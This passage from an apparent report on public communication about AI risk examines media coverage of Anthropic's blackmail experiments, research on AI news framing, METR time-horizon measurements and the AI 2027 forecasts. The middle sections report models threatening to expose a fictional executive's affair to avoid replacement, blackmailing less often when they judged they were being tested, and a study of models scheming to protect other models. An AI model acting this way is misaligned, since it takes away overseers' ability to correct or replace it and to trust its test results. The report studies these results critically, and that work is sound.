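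The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the hypothesis, in which fear of one harm immediately drives out concern about another. Hoes kept the claim suitably limited in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. But the critics were mainly worried about newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, and an experiment in which people read five headlines in one sitting cannot show how months of coverage affect any of these. These resources are also limited in a way that questionnaire ratings are not, since a person can rate both risks highly even when an editor has room for only one of the two stories on the front page.

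### Attention to present harms after 2023

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones diverts money and legislative attention. At the end of that month, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

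Britain's AI Safety Summit that November gives the critics better support. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That may be true, but the year's most prominent meeting on AI still gave most of its discussion of risk to dangers the critics thought were getting too much attention.

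Funding for work on present harms continued after the statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were also more common after the warnings than in the months just before.

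None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Overall interest in AI grew enormously after ChatGPT's release, so present harms could have received more attention than before but a smaller share of the total. Almost all of these figures also come from 2023, which is too early to show a slow change in what foundations and governments fund.

Arvind Narayanan, who had helped write the reply to the extinction statement on the day it appeared, wrote when Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction and had thought so for more than a year. He did not believe distraction had occurred in policy either, because since the 2023 executive order people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Bender has not changed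 her mind, and in May 2026 she described AI companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

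## Blackmail in a laboratory test and how the news frames AI

The 2023 extinction statement gave no evidence, so readers had no results to compare with its headlines. A later alarming story came from an experiment. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page "system card", a report on how the model behaved in safety tests. In one test, set at a fictional company, the model blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. Many headlines did not mention that the scenario was fictional.

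Anthropic had told the model to act as an assistant at the invented company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model then received emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and had the same values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

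The model's only alternative to blackmail was to accept its replacement. When Anthropic gave it more options, it showed a "strong preference" for ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic called such extreme behaviour "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The 84% figure is compatible with that description because it is the rate within a single situation that Anthropic built to provoke bad behaviour.

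### From the system card to the headlines

The reporters all worked from the same document but reported different parts of it. The table compares the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New AI Model Would Rather Ruin Your Life Than Be Turned Off*, and Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025) in Entrepreneur magazine.

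| Report | Scenario invented? | How often? | Only two options? | Other companies' models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | In the text only | "Often" | Yes | Yes |
| Shibu | In the text only | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | Not mentioned | 84% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Semafor | In the headline and text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Shibu's article contained all four facts, but its headline and first sentence said that the model would probably blackmail people who tried to shut it down. The system card did not support that prediction for ordinary users. The headline therefore fits this report's definition of fearmongering, even though the article corrected the impression. The Daily Caller News Foundation mentioned "test runs" but did not tell readers that Anthropic had made up the engineer and his affair.

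Headlines also left out context that careful reporters included in their articles. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, called the test "fictional and highly contrived", but anyone who saw only the headline would have thought the model had threatened a real engineer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline but said only in the text that it "requires context".

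Some reports also wrongly linked the blackmail to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards than any earlier one. The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that results like these had prompted the decision, but Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the stricter safety level was largely about the risk that the model might help someone make nuclear or biological weapons. A reader who missed this could easily conclude that Anthropic considered its model a dangerous blackmailer and released it anyway.

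The reports that left out other companies made Anthropic's model look uniquely bad. In May the only evidence about the others was a post by Aengus Lynch, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that "We see blackmail across all frontier models". The omission rewarded companies that published less, though a cautious reporter might have hesitated to repeat an employee's unpublished claim about his competitors. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, and worried that the reaction to Anthropic's openness would encourage others to keep quiet. Goldman thought "fear-mongering headlines" about an evil AI helped nobody, and wanted companies to publish such results and journalists to explain them.

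### The same test on sixteen models

Anthropic published the evidence for Lynch's claim in June in *Agentic misalignment*, which describes tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as Alex, an email assistant at an invented firm. In the main version, the model had instructions to serve American interests. The emails it read then showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals. A second version kept the replacement but removed the conflict over goals. Each figure below is the share of 100 runs in which the model attempted blackmail.

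| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 0% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1, the model without a system card, blackmailed the executive in four out of five runs when its goals conflicted with the firm's. But Lynch's claim that the behaviour appeared "regardless of what goals they're given" was too strong. Six of the 16 models blackmailed the executive in no more than 1% of runs when they faced replacement but no goal conflict. No model blackmailed the executive in a control version with neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict.

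These percentages show that the models can be pushed into blackmail, but they do not measure how often AI blackmails people. Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off alternatives to blackmail by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. Anthropic said it knew of no case of AI blackmail in real use.

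Two further results make the finding harder to dismiss. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still high for behaviour they had prohibited. They also asked the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test, and in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. If models behave better when they notice a test, tests may understate the danger. But Anthropic warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

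Fortune (2025) covered the June results and reported that other companies' models had also misbehaved and that Anthropic had deliberately limited their choices. The following spring, Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, introduced a new study by recalling that leading models would sometimes "go to great lengths" to avoid shutdown, "even resorting to attempted blackmail in some experiments". This was accurate but left out the main qualification, so a new reader could not tell that the experimenters had left the models no other way to stay online. The omission is a small example of the process Kasperson and colleagues described.

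### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, criticised this whole line of research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of "scheming", secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In the best-known case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee his team had taught to sign, and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

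Summerfield and colleagues found that researchers in both fields credited their subjects with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

Anthropic's study is open to the first criticism. It describes models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", although the researchers had designed the scenarios so that only the harmful action would work. The second criticism applies less well. The study quotes striking extracts, but Anthropic also ran each scenario 100 times per model and compared the results with a control. The third criticism is the most damaging. Anthropic could not say how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, from faulty reasoning that the company needed the model, or from suspicion of the set-up, and suspected a mixture. Journalists who write in a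 headline that the model wanted to save itself are choosing one of these explanations without evidence.

Anthropic defends artificial tests on the grounds that they give early warning. It thought the exact scenarios were unlikely but possible, and expected similar ones to become more common as companies gave AI more tasks. This is a good argument for running the tests. If models carried out a billion tasks a day, a situation that came up only once in a hundred million tasks would still come up about ten times a day. One run is also enough to refute a claim that a model would never do something. But showing that a model will probably do it to "you" requires evidence from ordinary use.

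### What AI news covers

The blackmail story was unusually dramatic, so it is a poor guide to AI news as a whole. For a long time, most of that news was favourable and came from the industry. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about companies' products, announcements and projects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) cites other studies from before ChatGPT, which found that newspapers wrote far more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics or regulation. More recent work has found the tone becoming more negative.

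Piper and Pearman compared English-language coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They collected 8,924 articles about AI that 12 news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024, and 4,000 articles on other subjects. Two language models summarised the moral of each article in one sentence, picked out keywords and rated its tone. People who checked a sample of 100 articles found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant.

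Cautionary morals, involving scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed or bias, were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from other regions, while morals involving progress, prosperity or cooperation were less common. But North American news was more negative in general. About 33% of its AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere, but the share was even higher for its articles on other subjects, at 41%. When Piper and Pearman controlled for tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points.

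This is good evidence against the idea that American journalists have singled out AI for alarm. The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 is harder to interpret. An article may be negative because it warns about AI, so adjusting for tone can remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure. "Caution" also included ethics, responsibility and regulation, so a calm article about a new safety rule could count as caution. English-language newspapers in China or the Middle East may also be quite different from what most people there read.

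The harms that journalists cover also vary between countries. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to find and classify harms in articles from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones.

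Coverage in the 7,893 American articles also varied with the outlet's politics. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets, but the two groups wrote about different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police had arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

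In coverage of unsafe AI, too, left-wing outlets concentrated on systems that worked badly or had weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. Two people who tell a pollster they worry about AI bias or AI safety could mean quite different things. These comparisons are less reliable than the large total number of articles suggests, because only about 460 came from right-wing outlets. The researchers could also collect only free articles, which leaves out much of what paywalled newspapers published.

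A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 16,312 articles reporting AI harms from 27 countries. About half mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental harms in 1.9%.

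Even in the period that included the pause letter and the extinction statement, most articles about AI's harms were about harms other than extinction. This offers some reassurance to critics who feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms. But the study counted a brief mention on an inside page the same as a front-page story, and its results don't show whether present harms would have had more coverage without the warnings. The language model also classified harms less reliably than in the six-country study, and the researchers reported only the six categories that it classified reliably enough.

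Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the ways people frame AI and did not try to measure how negative the coverage was. They used software to group related words in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, from 2018 onwards. They also did 57 interviews with 44 people who worked in AI, some in 2021 and some in 2023.

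Researchers identified three recurring disputes about AI. The first, about method, is whether people design an AI system's abilities or the abilities emerge from training on a huge scale. The second, about mind, is whether AI is a tool or something more like a person. The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The researchers also found that people used frames to help decide who was responsible for AI's effects.

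The blackmail headlines implied a position in the dispute about mind. "AI system resorts to blackmail" presents the system as the actor and leaves out the researchers who wrote the emails and removed the other options. "Researchers get AI system to blackmail a fictional engineer" describes the same event but holds both the researchers and the system responsible. Anthis and colleagues catalog such frames but do not show that one is more accurate than another.

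### Why the news takes this form

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars thought most of these stories were either too hopeful or too frightening, and blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies, which all profit from attention. Stories about everyday uses of AI were less sensational, so they attracted less attention and advertising. These are the opinions of people who study AI, and Chubb and colleagues did not observe any newsrooms. But the blackmail story shows several of the pressures the scholars described.

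The blackmail story was new, because few people had heard of an AI model blackmailing anyone. It also had a conflict, with a secret affair, a threat and a deadline. According to the BBC, Anthropic concluded overall that the model's worrying behaviour was not a major new risk and that the model would generally behave safely. That conclusion was at least as important to anyone thinking of using the model, but it would have made a dull headline.

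Most of the information came from Anthropic. Journalists had a day or so to read 120 pages about a model they could not have tested in the same way. They quoted the system card, Anthropic's employees and its executives, whom Axios questioned at the company's developer conference. Even the main outside criticism, by the testing group Apollo Research, had appeared in the system card. The coverage was alarming, but industry still led it in much the same sense as in 2018.

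Headlines have to be short, editors often write them, and they compete with every other headline on the page, so qualifications are usually cut first. But lack of space is a weak excuse, because Semafor needed only two extra words, "in simulations", to tell readers the most important fact about the test.

### What readers believe

Counting articles does not show who read them, how much they read or whether they believed it. Researchers mostly study news coverage and public attitudes separately. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on experiments within surveys, while only 3.2% analysed the news. A survey can show that people are worried, and a content analysis can show that newspapers are gloomy, but neither shows that one caused the other. Worried readers may choose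 gloomy newspapers, and editors may print what they think worried readers want.

In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, while Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made almost no difference. Neither study used the blackmail story. Goldman feared that headlines about the blackmail story would leave people wondering whether their chatbot was plotting against them, which is plausible but still a guess.

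## AI 2027 and "Something Big Is Happening": telling the public how fast AI moves

Readers could check the blackmail headlines against an existing report of what a model had done, but they can't do that with warnings about what models will do and when. Two such warnings reached very large audiences. *AI 2027*, which five writers released in April 2025, is a story that gives dates for its events and is supported by a forecasting model. "Something Big Is Happening", which the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted in February 2026, draws on his own experience and a comparison with the weeks before the COVID-19 lockdowns.

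### The time horizon

Most public argument about the speed of AI centers on one chart from METR, a non-profit research group. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters.

METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a set reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success is

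P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that a model can do any two hours of somebody's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with results that a computer can check, and the people METR times know no more about the project than a new employee would. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

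METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196.5 days (about six and a half months) since 2019, and about every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. The difference adds up over several doublings. A one-hour horizon would reach eight hours after three doublings, which would take 21 months at seven months per doubling and 12 months at four.

| Time from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
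|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 35 hours | 512 hours |

One forecaster expects AI to handle a week's work after three years, and the other expects three months' work. Someone who saw AI go from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks in four months, and expected it to gain another hour every four months, would predict ten-hour tasks after three years.

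Experts make mistakes about doubling too. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, managed about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well, and it now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

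The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a consistent error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

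It is therefore a mistake to read the chart as a measure of general ability, as Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) did when it told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The doubling also cannot continue forever, as the grey goo calculation showed. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but early on, a curve that later flattens looks just like one that doesn't.

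### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranked first in a large forecasting competition. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

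The plot of AI 2027 depends on a feedback loop. OpenBrain, a fictional company, builds an AI that writes code better than the company's best engineers. Much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so research speeds up, and the company soon has an AI that does the research better than people can. That AI speeds up research again and leads to superintelligence, all within 2027. If AI triples the pace of research, a year's progress takes four months, and part of that progress is an AI that raises the pace further. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the AI kills almost everybody and one in which people slow AI development in time.

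Each step could fail. Good programmers do not always make good researchers, because researchers also have to choose which questions are worth asking. Research also requires experiments, and a company with a million AI researchers would still have to divide a limited number of computer chips among them.

Kokotajlo and colleagues described all this as their "best guess" and as one of many possible futures. A detailed story is less likely than any one of its parts. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goal their fictional AI ends up with, because any exact guess would be unlikely. But the detail gave readers something definite to check, whereas most warnings about AI, including the 22-word extinction statement, have no date.

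The date caused trouble, though, because the writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but that it would probably arrive later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 70% chance that the event happens after it. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2029.

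The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario, gave three median dates for the arrival of a "superhuman coder": 2028, 2030 and 2033, each from a different forecaster or group. Lifland's median was 2030, with a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. A reader in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that the title named a year the writers did not believe in, so events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. One of the writers replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each forecaster. The reply was accurate, but few people who hear a title read a footnote about medians. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the main page explaining the difference.

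### How a scenario became a prediction

A podcast host at Lawfare treated AI 2027 as a prediction by asking Kokotajlo what future we could expect. Kokotajlo began his answer by saying that AI 2027 was "a scenario forecast" and just one of many possibilities.

The same thing happened when the forecasts changed. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which made it sound as if Kokotajlo had set a date for human extinction and then postponed it. The new forecast described in the article gave no such date. The article did say that extinction came in one possible ending, and it quoted a post in which Kokotajlo explained that the group had already expected a date later than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and had since moved it back slightly further.

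The journalists were careless, but Kokotajlo and colleagues had made the error easy by choosing a title with a single year in it, a novelistic style, and an ending in which nearly everybody dies. These choices helped the scenario spread but didn't convey a range of dates that extended beyond 2050.

### The curve that bends upwards

Critics of the forecasting model focused on how it handled the time horizon. In an Alignment Forum discussion, a reader asked why *AI 2027* used a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The reader thought an ordinary exponential curve would put everything years later.

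A forecaster who assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the last has settled much of the answer before looking at any measurement. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 40 months, so the horizon is infinite after 40 months, whether it started at one hour or one minute.

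There are reasons to expect the length of tasks AI can complete to double faster over time. A person who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, so at some point extra length should stop adding difficulty. And if AI speeds up research, the doublings should get closer together. The shorter doubling time since 2023 fits this. But when METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. GPT-5's result did not support the steeper curve either. A commenter on tdo's thread pointed out in August 2025 that the line in AI 2027 reached about four hours at 80% reliability by the end of that year, nearly ten times GPT-5's result.

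The writers replied that they had formed their views and mostly finished the scenario before METR published its chart. That means a bad fit had not misled them, but also that the chart illustrated their opinion more than it supported it. They later accepted much of the criticism, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgment. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding.

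### Later, then earlier

The published forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table includes different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Date | Forecast |
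|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for a superhuman coder; Lifland's median is 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
| 16 August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

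They also made a smaller correction four days after publication, moving the late end of Lifland's range from 2050 to some time after it.

Between forecasts, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the project's own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates forward in April. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two forecasting methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to the one from time horizons.

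The largest change came next, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

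The forecasters worked out from this that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. That would put reality five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in August they had thought it was behind.

### Honesty or weak evidence?

A good forecaster should change dates as evidence comes in, but not always in the same direction, because a forecaster who can see that the next revision will probably be earlier should make it now. The project's record is respectable by this standard. It moved its dates later when progress was slower than expected, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to frighten people. It also published its errors, its code and the range of views among its members.

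But the size of the last change is a reason to trust the forecasts less. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the forecasters thought they saw in November. A sound model will occasionally give such low odds to something that happens, but the forecasters concluded that theirs was wrong and could not establish why. Their frequent revisions were honest, but also showed how little the evidence had constrained the dates.

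The new evidence has its own weaknesses. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 than 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. At 1.3 or 1.4, AI's contribution would be well below the 1.7 that the November forecast depends on. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

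The full title of the November update included the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. As with AI 2027 itself, the title went much further than the forecast in the text. According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the METR report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments had not held Anthropic back so far, though it still could, and Davidson thought an explosion "far from inevitable".

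Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected many such reactions and included a section on the sceptics. These forecasts should not count as independent confirmation, because most respond to the same partly hidden report.

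The November forecast applies only if governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI development. That condition is reasonable, but if the pause recommended with the forecast takes place, nobody will ever know whether the date was right. Otherwise, we will be able to judge the forecast at the end of 2027.

### Shumer's February 2020

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant. In an essay that Fortune reprinted as *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember February 2020, when people who stockpiled toilet paper seemed foolish. About three weeks later, he wrote, "the entire world changed". He thought AI was at the same stage and would bring changes much bigger than COVID had.

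Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* says the essay reportedly drew more than 80 million views. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of a New York Magazine interview, had warned that view counts on X are not always reliable. A view also means only that a post appeared on a screen. Even a critic, Pavón, wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had "read" it over 70 million times.

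Most of the essay was impression and advice, but three of its claims are open to checking.

1. On coding, Shumer said he could describe a program in plain English, leave for several hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections.
2. On speed, he said that AI could complete tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, and that this length was doubling about every seven months, or perhaps every four.
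3. On jobs, he repeated a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and suggested that this was conservative.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied that Shumer had offered no data showing that the new systems could write complicated programs without errors. He also pointed out that Shumer had not told readers that METR's figure was based on a success rate of only 50%. In *Something Big Is Being Sold*, Kumar went through the essay claim by claim and similarly concluded that almost nothing in it was a lie but that Shumer had removed the context.

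Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, said Shumer was right about only one thing, that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed. They called the tone and the rest of the essay irresponsible. Pavón criticized the comparison with COVID, arguing that a virus spreads without anyone's permission, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules.

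Later evidence has mostly supported Shumer on speed. His figures matched METR's, and the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon after his essay. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Marcus was right about reliability. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). These systems were better than the ones Shumer had used nine months earlier, and OpenAI had every reason to use them well. Shumer's account of his own work may still be accurate, because an app that one person designs and tests is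 easier than code that has to fit into a large existing system, but he presented his experience as a sign of what was about to happen to everyone.

It is too early to settle the claim about jobs, because the prediction Amodei made in 2025 runs until 2030. Shumer's main argument for it was that what had happened to programmers would happen to lawyers, accountants and doctors. But a computer can run code to test whether it works, so developers can train a model on millions of automatically marked attempts. Much of the work in those other professions can't be tested this way. Nobody can mark legal advice as quickly, for example, because a contract may not fail until years after someone signs it.

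Nothing as sudden as the lockdowns followed in the rest of 2026. The comparison usefully showed that a quantity that keeps doubling can look negligible until shortly before it is overwhelming. But it also implied that similar disruption was a few weeks away, for which Shumer had no evidence. Both this implication and his claim that the work needed no corrections raised more alarm than his knowledge justified, apparently through carelessness rather than design. He asked little of his audience, telling CNBC that his core message was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI. By the cost-loss rule, spending an evening trying a chatbot needs very little justification. The advice also suits someone who sells AI software, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't refute them.

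### AI as normal technology

The best-developed alternative to both texts is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month as AI 2027. By "normal" they meant that AI would change the world over decades, through the choices of people and institutions. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

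Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that forecasts of speed tend to merge: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations restructure around them. Capability can advance quickly in the first stage without speeding up the later ones. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains required them to redesign whole buildings so that each machine had its own motor, and to retrain the workers, and came only some forty years after the first power stations.

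The later stages are slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. To find out whether an AI is safe to use for diagnosis, a hospital has to try it on a small scale, watch for errors and work out who is responsible for them. Exam scores can't replace that trial, and a more capable model doesn't make patients' outcomes arrive any sooner. Benchmarks also tend to test the parts of a job that are easiest to specify and score. On this view, models' time horizons could double many times while the economy changed at an ordinary speed.

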